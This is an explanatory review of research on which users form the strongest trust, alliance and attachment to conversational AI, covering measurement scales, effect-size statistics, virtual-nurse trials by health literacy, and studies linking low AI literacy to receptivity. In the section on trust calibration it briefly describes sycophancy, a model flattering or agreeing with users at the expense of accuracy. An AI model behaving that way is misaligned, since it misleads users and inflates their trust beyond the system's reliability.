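# Which users form the strongest trust and attachment to conversational AI, and why it matters

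## Alliance, trust, attachment and reliance: what the studies measure

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person. Early studies of how people bond with these agents used scripted characters, whose lines a designer had written in advance. Most agents now run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and compose a new reply each time. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, while Replika is a companion chatbot, one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

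One person may ask a conversational agent a question and close the window, while another says good night to the same agent. Researchers have studied which users form the strongest trust and attachment, looking mainly at age, loneliness, distress, anxiety about close relationships, and literacy, including AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail). This matters because a person who trusts a system more than its reliability warrants will act on its mistakes, and a person who is alone or unwell may have nobody nearby to catch those mistakes.

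For each of these traits, it is usually possible to make opposite guesses that both sound sensible. People who know little about AI might overrate it, or they might avoid it because it is unfamiliar. Lonely people might welcome a listener that never tires, or they might expect a chatbot to disappoint them, as they expect everyone else to. More data alone will not settle which users form the "strongest" trust and attachment, because the answer depends on what a study measures, and studies that look alike often measure different things.

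### Five things a study can measure

The oldest measure comes from psychotherapy. In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin described the working alliance between a client and a therapist as an emotional bond plus agreement on the goals of the work and the tasks needed to reach them. Ten years later, Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg turned this idea into the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire with 12 statements for each of the three parts. A typical bond statement is "I believe ___ likes me", with the helper's name in the gap. Researchers who study agents, from an early trial of a virtual hospital nurse onward, have often used only the bond items. A high score then means that the user feels liked and respected, but does not show whether the user and agent were working towards the same thing. The bond items also cover mutual trust and confidence in the helper's ability, so a bond score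 partly measures trust.

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system, or the belief that it is competent or well-meaning. Many questionnaires combine beliefs about competence and intentions into one score. The trust-in-automation scale that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000 includes "The system is reliable", which concerns competence, and "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs", which also concerns intentions and counts against trust. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) cites research on AI support for social anxiety in which people with more severe problems came to trust the system because it seemed empathetic and non-judgemental, while its inaccuracy and poor memory limited trust among people with milder symptoms. A single trust score would not show that the two groups judged the system on different qualities. Volpato and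 colleagues also point out that two decades of research have produced no agreed model of trust between people and AI.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on each task. A user with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's spelling corrections without checking them but verify everything it writes about drug doses. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can make trust less calibrated because the user may take agreement as a sign of competence.

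Most surveys use "emotional attachment to AI" loosely, to mean a felt bond with an agent. *Beyond Overlap*, a study of how far people include AI in their sense of self, includes a sample item from one attachment questionnaire, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale: "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." This item measures a wish for reassurance at least as much as a bond, which is a problem for studies of attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance in close relationships. A standard item for attachment anxiety, from *How Attachment to Dogs and to Other Humans Relate to Mental Health*, is "I often worry that romantic partners don't really love me." People who agree with one statement will probably tend to agree with the other, because both are about wanting more love than one is getting. Some of the correlation between attachment anxiety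 and attachment to AI may therefore come from overlap between the questionnaires.

Other scales divide the bond into different parts. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale over five studies with 1,259 participants. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the scale measures emotional closeness, social substitution (AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (respect or moral consideration for the AI). A person could score high on normative regard out of principle rather than attachment.

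Emotional dependence means needing an agent to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable. An invented example of a scale item is "I cannot calm down until I have talked to the chatbot." A person can feel affection for an agent without any of this. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes the two by how strongly a person relies on the conversation to manage distress and keep control over engagement. It adds that people who use an agent for similar amounts of time may enjoy it casually or give it a central role in their emotional lives, so hours of use cannot distinguish affection from dependence. Many dependence scales don't distinguish them well either. Researchers adapted a number of these scales from questionnaires on smartphone, internet or social media addiction, and *A scoping review on the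 mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales of addiction symptoms may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, the kind a person has on a calculator.

Reliance is what a user does, such as following the system's advice or turning to it for help, regardless of what the user says about trust. Surveys have to measure it through self-report, with statements such as "I use what the chatbot writes without checking it" (another illustrative item). *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) defines reliance by how far the student keeps control of the ideas and how critically the student evaluates the output before using it. Laboratory researchers can observe reliance directly by recording whether people change an answer after seeing the system's advice, and formulas for appropriate reliance use these records.

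Observing behaviour is useful because people describe their own behaviour inaccurately. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Part of that gap may reflect a broad definition of "companionship-style", and a student who thanks a chatbot or mentions a bad day is not necessarily looking for a friend. But the definition alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 80 percentage points.

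The same user can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Denise, an invented letting agent, drafts all her letters to tenants with a general-purpose assistant and sends most of them without reading them. She relies on it heavily and has great trust in its competence, but she feels nothing for it. If her employer switched to a rival product, she would complain about the new menus and carry on. After a divorce she also installs a companion chatbot and talks to it most evenings. She grows fond of it and believes it is on her side, but it has given her wrong dates and a wrong recipe, and she wouldn't take its word on anything important. She is attached to this second system and trusts its intentions, but she has little trust in its competence and doesn't rely on its advice. She would count as emotionally dependent on it only if she couldn't settle without it. A researcher who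 asked Denise about "AI" without saying which system would get an average of two very different relationships.

Some statistical evidence supports keeping these things apart. Uncular and Ali (2026) gave a Turkish version of the LLM-D12 questionnaire to 387 regular users of language models. As in the original version, the answers fell into two clusters, instrumental dependency (needing the model for tasks) and relational dependency (treating it as a social partner). *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports that the overall structure also held in Spain, but that items about sharing one's private life were less strongly related to the rest of the relational cluster. The same item can apparently be a better sign of a bond for some respondents than for others.

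### When a bond counts as attachment

In psychology "attachment" has a narrower meaning than fondness. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory to explain the tie between infants and the adults who look after them, and later researchers extended it to adult couples and other close bonds. An attachment bond in this sense has four functions:

- **Closeness** (proximity maintenance): the person wants to stay near the attachment figure, physically or in mind.
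- **Safe haven**: the person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed.
- **Secure base**: the figure's support gives the person the confidence to go off, explore and act independently.
- **Separation distress**: absence or loss of the figure brings anxiety, longing or grief.

An ordinary comfort such as chocolate can be a safe haven of sorts, but it isn't a secure base, because it doesn't give anyone the confidence to take on a frightening new job.

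Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues applied definitions this strict to the published evidence in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), they selected 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. They separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from generative ones, and looked at what each study had measured. They concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That support might count as a safe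 haven, but it does not establish a secure base or distress at separation.

The review has real weaknesses. The record-by-record logs of the original database search did not survive, so nobody can check what the team screened out or why. In a second phase, the team checked every included source against published records, dropped a doctoral dissertation and a technical healthcare survey, and added a study it had overlooked. These checks help prevent misdescribed studies but do little to find missing ones, and the team itself calls the set non-exhaustive. The twelve studies cover robots, voice assistants and chatbots, so there are only a few for any one technology. The review's verdict is also limited to what the studies can prove, and respondents may feel separation distress that a survey doesn't detect because it has no questions about separation.

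Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), arguing that all four functions appear among users of companion chatbots. Replika users in one study rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, whereas ChatGPT users in a similar study rated the assistant as less close than all their human relationships. As evidence of separation distress, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. Their expected disappointment was not noticeably higher than for other products, which suggests that the mourning was more than annoyance at losing a service. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. It consists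 largely of spillover effects, such as students feeling more connected to their university after six weeks with a wellness-oriented companion.

The mourning results are the best reason to think that some users do more than like the product, but they are not conclusive. De Freitas draws the four functions from several studies with different participants, while the strict definition requires one person's bond to serve all four. The comparisons of closeness and mourning come from people who were already active Replika users, which leaves out anyone who tried the app and felt nothing. Among committed users of companion chatbots, there seems to be good evidence for separation distress but little for a secure base. Neither should be assumed for someone who uses an assistant for email.

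Researchers disagree partly over what "attachment" means. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, found three definitions in the literature. Some researchers treat the AI as a possession and measure how far it supports or extends the owner's sense of self. Others compare it to a pet and measure how far it stands in for human company. A third group applies the model of human attachment and looks for a safe haven and a secure base. Shu and colleagues define the bond as one-way, since the AI does not form one in return. Guler, Coskun and colleagues (2026) put the word in quotation marks in their title, *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*. Below, "attachment to AI" means the felt bond, whether or not it passes the fourfold test.

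The term "addiction" needs the same care. Dolan explains that problematic use involves losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not meet that standard. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes, though some researchers have borrowed the criteria for existing behavioural addictions. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound construct at all, while *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of online forums that distinguished three types. Forum posts can show what problems people have with chatbots, but not how common those problems are.

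### Reading the numbers

Most findings about who trusts or bonds with AI come as one of three statistics. The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two scores move together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1, and its square gives the share of the variation that the two scores have in common. By the usual rule of thumb 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, but even a "large" correlation leaves a great deal of room for exceptions. Suppose that r is the correlation between loneliness and attachment to AI, and that both scores follow a bell curve:

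| r | Variation in common | Chance that a person of above-average loneliness is also above average in attachment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

Cohen's d compares two groups, such as patients with low and with adequate health literacy, by dividing the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. At d = 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figure is 56% at d = 0.2 and 71% at d = 0.8. Effect size is different from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could easily produce a result. In a survey of several thousand people, a correlation too small to matter can be highly significant.

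A standardised regression coefficient, β, is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the other traits in the model stay fixed. With a single trait, β equals r. With two traits it is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each trait with the outcome and r₁₂ is the correlation between the traits. Take invented figures: loneliness correlates 0.30 with attachment to AI, attachment anxiety correlates 0.40 with it, and the two traits correlate 0.50 with each other. The coefficient for loneliness is then (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.75, or about 0.13. Lonely people in this example are still noticeably more attached, as the 0.30 indicates. But once a researcher knows how anxious someone is, learning that the person is also lonely adds little. Two studies can thus report quite different numbers for loneliness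 because one of them controlled for anxiety, with no disagreement about the facts.

A moderator is a trait or condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. One candidate is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study in which participants rated statements such as "I think AI is alive." Anxiously attached people reported more problematic use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike. Statisticians test for moderation by adding the product of the two traits to the regression. If its coefficient differs from zero, the effect of one trait depends on the level of the other. A mediator, by contrast, is a step between cause and effect, as when anxiety leads to a bond and the bond leads to heavier use.

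All of these numbers can come from a cross-sectional study, in which researchers measure everything at one time. A trait that predicts attachment in such a study may not cause it. People might turn to chatbots because they are lonely, chatbot use might make them lonelier by leaving less time for friends, or a bereavement might lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. All three could produce the same correlation in a single survey. Recruiting only current users of companion chatbots can distort the correlation further, because it leaves out lonely people who never wanted one.

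This limits much of the literature. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI. Most were cross-sectional, and Yan rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and, like Impram and Szabo's team, did not keep complete search records. Following people over time helps to establish which came first. Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause, but while researchers can randomly assign people to a warm or neutral chatbot, they cannot assign them an age, a diagnosis or a fear of rejection.

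## The first evidence: hospital patients and a virtual nurse

The question of which users bond most with a conversational agent goes back to a project at Boston Medical Center, a large hospital serving mainly poor and minority patients. About 58% of the patients had inadequate health literacy, meaning they struggled with the reading and arithmetic needed for health care. This is a particular problem on the day they go home, when the average patient has ten medicines and several appointments to keep track of.

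*A reengineered hospital discharge program to decrease rehospitalization* (2009) reports an earlier trial of 749 patients at the hospital, in which a nurse arranged follow-up appointments, checked medicines and taught patients about their care. Return visits to hospital fell by 30%, but the teaching took up to an extra hour of a nurse's time per patient. Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, therefore worked with the hospital's doctors to build an animated nurse that could do the teaching.

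### A session with the virtual nurse

*Taking the Time to Care*, by Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack, describes a virtual nurse, named Louise or Elizabeth, who followed a script. The script covered 2,254 medicines and had 550 dialogue states, each a point in the conversation with its own lines and possible replies. The nurse spoke in a synthetic voice with matching gestures, and patients answered by touching a screen. The designers decided against speech recognition because hospital rooms are noisy and the software of the time handled many patients' accents badly.

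Staff wheeled the screen to the bed, gave the patient a personal booklet of instructions and explained the controls in under a minute. Most reply buttons were simple, such as "OK", "Yes", "No" and "What?". The character greeted the patient, chatted a little, and explained its role and the booklet's purpose. It then went through the booklet in order, pointing to a picture of each page while the patient followed on paper.

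After the section on medicines, the patient answered a few multiple-choice questions with the booklet open. If the patient answered incorrectly, the virtual nurse directed them to the right page, and if they failed a second time, it alerted a human nurse. It then covered appointments, diet, and exercise, reminded the patient to write down questions for the doctor, and went over the diagnosis. A session typically lasted 30 to 40 minutes and ended with a list of unresolved questions for a human nurse.

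The designers also wrote lines solely to build a relationship with the patient. The character used the patient's name, made small talk and the occasional joke, responded sympathetically where the script allowed, referred to earlier conversations and offered breaks. In two pilot studies, the first with 30 volunteers and the second with 19 hospital patients, the team randomly assigned people to a version with or without these lines. The volunteers rated the version with the lines as friendlier. Patients who got that version felt more cared for, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07).

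The two pilots gave no reason to expect people with low health literacy to form a stronger bond with the character. In the first pilot, volunteers with adequate literacy felt more cared for by the character than the other volunteers did. Any effect of literacy seen in one pilot did not appear in the other.

### Who reported the stronger bond

The full trial was to enrol 750 patients and compare the virtual nurse with the usual discharge procedure. Its main purpose was to reduce readmissions. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists two hypotheses for the project, both about readmission. The comparisons of bond scores were therefore secondary, and the team made them while the trial was still running.

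*Response to a Relational Agent by Hospital Patients with Depressive Symptoms* (Bickmore, Mitchell and colleagues) analysed 131 patients who had used the agent. To measure health literacy, the team had patients read 66 medical words aloud and counted a ninth-grade reading level (about age 14) or above as adequate. A score of 10 or more out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire counted as major depressive symptoms. After the session, staff read out the 12 bond items from the Working Alliance Inventory, and patients answered each on a scale from 1 to 7.

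Patients with inadequate literacy gave the agent an average bond score of 5.9, compared with 5.4 for patients with adequate literacy (d = 0.47). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient with inadequate literacy would give a higher score than one with adequate literacy about 63% of the time. The difference is noticeable but too small to reliably predict how any one patient will feel. Both averages were well above the middle of the scale.

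The gap for depression was larger, 6.2 against 5.5 (d = 0.58, or about a 66% chance), but only 19 of the 131 patients had major depressive symptoms, so a few unusual scores among them could change the result a lot. Those 19 were also more eager to continue with the agent, at 6.6 against 5.6 out of 7, but their ratings of satisfaction and ease of use were similar to the other patients'. Much more evidence on distress has since come from other kinds of agent.

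Across the whole sample, patients with higher bond scores tended to say they were more likely to follow the agent's advice, a medium-sized correlation of 0.32. This did little harm here because doctors had reviewed the script and a human nurse handled whatever the software could not answer.

### Why the same trial gives different answers

The literacy result looked weaker when Bickmore and colleagues correlated literacy scores with bond scores instead of comparing two groups. The correlation was only −0.123, which means the two scores share about 1.5% of their variation. A correlation that small could easily arise by chance in 131 patients.

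A second analysis of the same trial found no significant overall difference between the literacy groups. *Usability of Conversational Agents by Patients with Inadequate Health Literacy* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and colleagues) drew on complete data from 143 patients as of August 2009. Only two of the 12 bond items differed significantly: "The agent and I respect each other" and "My relationship with the agent is important to me." The team took both as signs that low-literacy patients were more inclined to treat the agent as a person. In October, however, *Addressing Health Literacy with Relational Agents* (Bickmore, 2009) again reported a significantly stronger alliance among patients with limited literacy, based on 157 patients.

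| Data | Inadequate literacy | Adequate literacy | Significant overall difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trial, 131 patients | 5.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Hospital trial, 143 patients | 5.80 | 5.49 | No |
| Hospital trial, 157 patients | not given | not given | Yes |
| Walking trial, 33 patients | 5.71 | 5.24 | No |

The cut-off may explain why the group comparison showed a larger effect than the correlation. Splitting a scale in two usually discards information and weakens a relationship, so a correlation of −0.12 would normally go with a d of about 0.2, less than half the reported figure. Both results could occur if the bond was strongest just below the cut-off. Of the 66 patients classed as having inadequate literacy, 34 read at seventh- or eighth-grade level. If those 34 bonded strongly and the poorest readers did not, the two groups would differ even though the bond did not rise steadily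 as literacy fell.

The first two analyses used the same cut-off, so it can't explain why they disagree, but they treated the scores differently. Most patients scored the agent near the top of the scale, so for the 131 patients the team reversed the scores and took logarithms before testing the difference. With the usual formula, log(8 − score), the step from 6 to 7 counts for 0.69 and the step from 1 to 2 for only 0.15, so differences among high scores get the most weight. The analysis of 143 patients used ordinary t-tests, with no mention of a transformation.

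The samples must have overlapped heavily, since the second had only 12 more patients than the first. A result that depends on a dozen patients or on a choice of formula is fragile, and repeatedly testing data as they come in makes it more likely that a significant result will arise by chance.

The lack of a significant result does not rule out a difference. If individual scores varied by about one point, as the first analysis suggests, the gap of 0.31 among the 143 patients is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from roughly zero to 0.65, which includes the half-point gap in the first analysis. Low-literacy patients in this hospital probably did report a slightly stronger bond, but the trial could not determine precisely how much stronger.

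Even then, literacy may not explain the difference in bond scores. The low-literacy patients among the 143 were on average six years older than the others, had less schooling, were less often white and had less experience with computers. Neither analysis adjusted the bond scores for these differences. People who have rarely used a computer may be more impressed by a virtual nurse, regardless of how well they read.

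### A stronger bond did not mean more use

The hospital patients had the agent brought to their beds, mostly for a single session. A second trial tested an agent that people had to use repeatedly. Inactive patients aged 65 or over took home a pedometer and a tablet with an animated exercise coach, which they were supposed to talk to every day for two months.

Bickmore and colleagues reported early data on 33 people. Participants with inadequate literacy completed about 27 of the 60 possible conversations, compared with 38 for the others. They also connected their pedometers in fewer sessions (64% against 84%), although that difference narrowly missed significance. Their average bond score was, if anything, higher. Judged by the questionnaires alone, the low-literacy group would have seemed more attached, even though they used the coach less according to the log files.

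The final results came from 263 people. Bickmore, Silliman and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Automated Exercise Coach for Older Adults*, found that people with the coach walked about 540 more steps a day at two months than a control group who had only pedometers. Among participants with adequate literacy, those with the coach walked significantly more than the control group at both two and twelve months. Among those with inadequate literacy, the difference was not significant at either point. These results don't prove that the coach worked better for one group, which would take a direct test of the difference between the two effects, but they give no sign that low-literacy users benefited more because they felt warmer towards the agent.

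Practical obstacles can matter more than feelings. *Virtual Patient Advocate to Reduce Ambulatory Adverse Drug Events* (2011), a project summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a version of the virtual nurse for patients to use at home after leaving hospital. Only four of the 24 patients assigned to it logged in, which the lead researcher attributed to a lack of internet access at home. Most patients in the study had high health literacy, so low health literacy is unlikely to be the main reason. *Project RED Reduces Hospital Readmissions* (2015) reports that the bedside version was still not in general use at Boston Medical Center.

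### Patience, or any attention at all

Bickmore and colleagues suggest that low-literacy patients bonded more because the agent explained things at the patients' own pace without judging them, which eased the stigma of not understanding. Comments from patients in the earlier studies support this explanation. One said that with a computer "you can go slow, go over things again", and another preferred Louise because "doctors are always in a hurry". Bickmore also quotes a participant in a laboratory study who would ask a human to repeat something once but not twice, for fear of seeming stupid.

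Some of the trial data fit this account. Low-literacy patients asked the agent significantly more questions, as one would expect if they felt freer to ask. They also scored higher on the mutual respect item (6.24 against 5.59), which could reflect relief at not being talked down to just as well as a mistaken belief that the software was a person.

It is also possible that these patients would have warmed to anyone or anything that gave them half an hour of attention. The team notes that depressed patients may react well to any new intervention, and takes the literacy result as partial reassurance. That reassurance is weak, because patients who are used to hurried explanations might also welcome any new intervention. The enthusiasm was also not confined to patients who struggled with reading. Only 24% of the 131 patients would rather have heard the information from a doctor or nurse, and in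 the laboratory study people at both levels of literacy were more satisfied with the agent than with a human explaining the same kind of document.

The team would have needed bond scores for an unhurried human nurse, or for a rushed agent, to separate the two explanations. The pilots varied the friendly lines at random, but with 19 and 30 people they were far too small to show whether those lines mattered more to patients with low literacy.

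The wording of the questions may also have contributed. People with less schooling tend to agree more readily with survey statements, whatever their content. In Horvath and Greenberg's original inventory, nine of the bond items are positive and three are negative, such as the feeling that the helper will stop working with you if you say the wrong thing. Among the 143 hospital patients, the low-literacy group averaged 5.86 on the nine positive items, compared with 5.44 for the others. On the three negative items, scored so that a higher number means a stronger bond, the low-literacy group averaged lower, at 5.39 compared with 5.63.

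If the team kept the original wording, a habit of saying yes would produce this pattern. But the differences on the three negative items are small, and in the walking trial only one of the three differed in the same direction. The habit may explain some of the gap, but there isn't enough evidence to say it explains all of it.

### Later studies of health literacy

In the closest successor, *The Impact of Health Literacy in a Virtual Agent Intervention*, 103 people with current or past breast cancer typed questions about clinical trials to an animated character. A language model composed the character's answers from a library of official health information. The 27 participants with low health literacy gave it an average trust score of 49.1 out of 60, compared with 41.9 for everyone else. This gap, with d at about 1.2, is much larger than the one in Boston.

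Low-literacy participants rated the character higher on good intentions, but competence ratings did not reliably differ. The researchers also randomly assigned people to a plain version or to one that showed empathy, used simpler language and matched the user's style. The version they used made no difference to overall trust, which counts somewhat against the idea that a gentle manner makes people trust the character.

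This gap may be smaller than it looks. Almost half of it comes from three items about risk, which the researchers reversed so that a high score means little perceived risk. Taken at face value, the scores show that participants with better literacy saw the character as well-meaning but fairly risky, which is odd. If the reversal failed, the low-literacy group saw more risk. Without those items, the gap shrinks to about 4 points out of 45. The literacy measure also differed from Boston's. It asked people how often they needed help with hospital materials, and those who say "often" may be more comfortable depending on others.

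Other recent studies did not find the same result. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, people who rated their own health literacy lower trusted the advice very slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. *Exploring the Influence of Multiple Virtual Agents* (2025), which tested 61 users to compare one animated agent with several, found that the effect on what people intended to do varied with their health literacy.

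*Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, however, cites research linking low health literacy to less trust in online health resources, including the output of AI tools. In the randomised trial reported in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, people with limited or marginal health literacy were also less inclined to use ChatGPT for lower-risk health questions, but literacy made no detectable difference for higher-risk ones.

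These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies put people in different situations. In Boston, staff brought the agent to the bedside, showed patients how to use it and asked for ratings after a conversation that had usually gone well. People deciding whether to ask ChatGPT about a symptom must start on their own, and those with low health literacy may avoid a system they would like if someone showed them how to use it.

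## Knowing less about how AI works

The findings on health literacy don't settle what AI literacy does, because a person can read well and handle numbers easily without knowing how a chatbot produces its answers. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in most of their data that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. In four polls they ran, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives who answered a survey at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

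### Two tests and seven studies

Marketing researchers Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as only what a person objectively knows about AI. They wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test, with questions such as where "the cloud" stores data and what training data are for. They also had Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 skills from an earlier list of AI competencies. One of these is which of four things does not run on AI (the answer is a basic calculator).

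Both tests cover AI broadly, and neither has a question about chatbots inventing facts. A few of the answers are debatable. For example, "General AI" is the correct name for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and "Strong AI" counts as wrong, although many people use the terms interchangeably. Scores on the 17-question test correlated 0.51 with general knowledge, so people who do badly on it tend to know less about other things too.

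The outcome in every study was receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI or have it do a task. A negative correlation in the table means that people with lower literacy tended to be more receptive. The correlations were calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four positive statements about AI | −0.60 |
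| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four positive statements about AI | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
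| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Depends on the task |

The country-level result looks the strongest but is the weakest evidence about individuals. It combines an Ipsos poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, with an index of each country's AI "talent". In countries with twice the talent score, agreement that AI products are beneficial, trustworthy and so on was about 6 percentage points lower. The difference falls to just under 4 points after adjusting for health, education and income. The index draws on AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it may measure the size of a country's AI workforce better than what a typical citizen knows about AI.

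Among individuals, the link between lower AI literacy and favourable views of AI is small to medium. In Study 4, people one standard deviation lower in AI literacy were about 0.46 points more favourable to AI on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, which covered AI products in general, the difference was only 0.09 points, which is statistically significant but too small to predict what any one person would do.

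### Magic, awe and the kind of task

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to awe. In their account, someone who doesn't know how a language model works sees it produce a funny story and assumes that this takes a sense of humour. A machine with a sense of humour seems magical, and the awe this inspires makes the person want to use it. Someone who knows that the model works by matching patterns can enjoy the same story without thinking the machine has a sense of humour.

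The evidence for the first step is fairly consistent. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", with correlations of −0.34 in Study 4 and −0.21 in Study 5. But part of this link is close to true by definition, because another of the statements is that AI's inner workings would look like a magic show if one could see them, and a person who knows how AI works is unlikely to agree.

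The later steps rest on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through a third variable. In Study 4, seeing AI as magical accounted for only between a tenth and a third of the link. Study 5 added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. In that study, the path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link. But participants answered everything in one sitting, so people who already like AI may describe it as awe-inspiring because they like it.

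An experiment would be more convincing, but the team's one attempt to vary how magical AI seemed was inconclusive. They asked 1,032 people how likely they were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday, describing AI music to some as enchanting and to others as efficient. The correlation between AI literacy and willingness was −0.12 after the enchanting description and −0.06 after the efficient one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

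Varying the task gives a better test of whether low-literacy users are responding to a machine that seems to have human qualities. If they are, the literacy gap should shrink when a task doesn't seem to need those qualities. Across the 26 tasks in Study 6, the gap was smaller for those that seemed more objective. In Study 7, Tully and colleagues paired tasks from the same field and randomly assigned people to consider either one that seemed to need human qualities or one that didn't. In cooking, the tasks were inventing a fusion dish to represent a culture and scaling up a recipe to feed 75 to 100 people. In health care, they were end-of-life counselling and analysing test results.

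People one standard deviation lower in AI literacy were about 0.35 points more favourable to AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, and about 0.24 points less favourable for other tasks. The kind of task mattered more than literacy. At average literacy, people favoured AI 1.17 points less for the first kind of task than for the second. Someone counted as "more receptive" in these studies may therefore still prefer a human counsellor, but less strongly.

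This reversal fits another odd result, that low-literacy participants did not think more highly of AI. In Study 5 they rated it as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. In two follow-up surveys of about 200 people each, they rated its use as slightly less ethical and no more capable. If wonder draws people towards AI while doubts about its abilities hold them back, removing the wonder should leave only the doubts, which is roughly what happened with recipe scaling. This account also explains why the link in Study 5 grew stronger when the team adjusted for capability and fear.

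Careless answering could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose attentive people mostly want a human for counselling and a computer for scaling recipes. People who click without reading will average near the middle of the scale on both, and they will also do badly on a knowledge test. Low scorers will then seem to favour AI more for counselling and less for recipes than high scorers do, even if they don't see AI as magical. Tully and colleagues did use attention checks, but several were as easy as 12 minus 4. In the student study, 42% failed a harder check, although excluding them did not change whether the result was significant. Carelessness probably can't explain everything, since it has no obvious connection to the differences between countries, but it makes the reversal less decisive than it first appears.

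### Wanting AI without trusting it more

Receptivity overlaps only partly with what other studies call trust or reliance. Studies 1 and 5 include a statement about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. The capability ratings in Study 5 are closer to a measure of trust in a system's competence. Unlike receptivity, these ratings were lower among people who knew less about AI. A summary from the American Marketing Association, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that selling AI as magical may lead consumers to overestimate it. That is a reasonable concern about advertising, but the low-literacy participants in these studies were not already overestimating AI compared with everyone else.

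Two of the studies provide some evidence about reliance. Students in Study 2 could say they would hand in a chatbot's work unchanged, which is an extremely uncritical form of reliance, but this was only a stated intention. Participants in Study 3 reported their actual use from memory. None of the seven studies measured attachment or covered companion chatbots, so they cannot show whether people who know less about AI are more likely to become attached to a chatbot.

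Study 3 also provides little evidence about chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed its public data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, confirming the overall link and then splitting it by type of tool. The original index averaged use of five types: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. For the four that don't centre on writing, each standard deviation of extra literacy was associated with about one-third lower odds of having used a given tool. The predicted chance of never having used one was 50% among people with very low literacy scores and 82% among those with very high scores.

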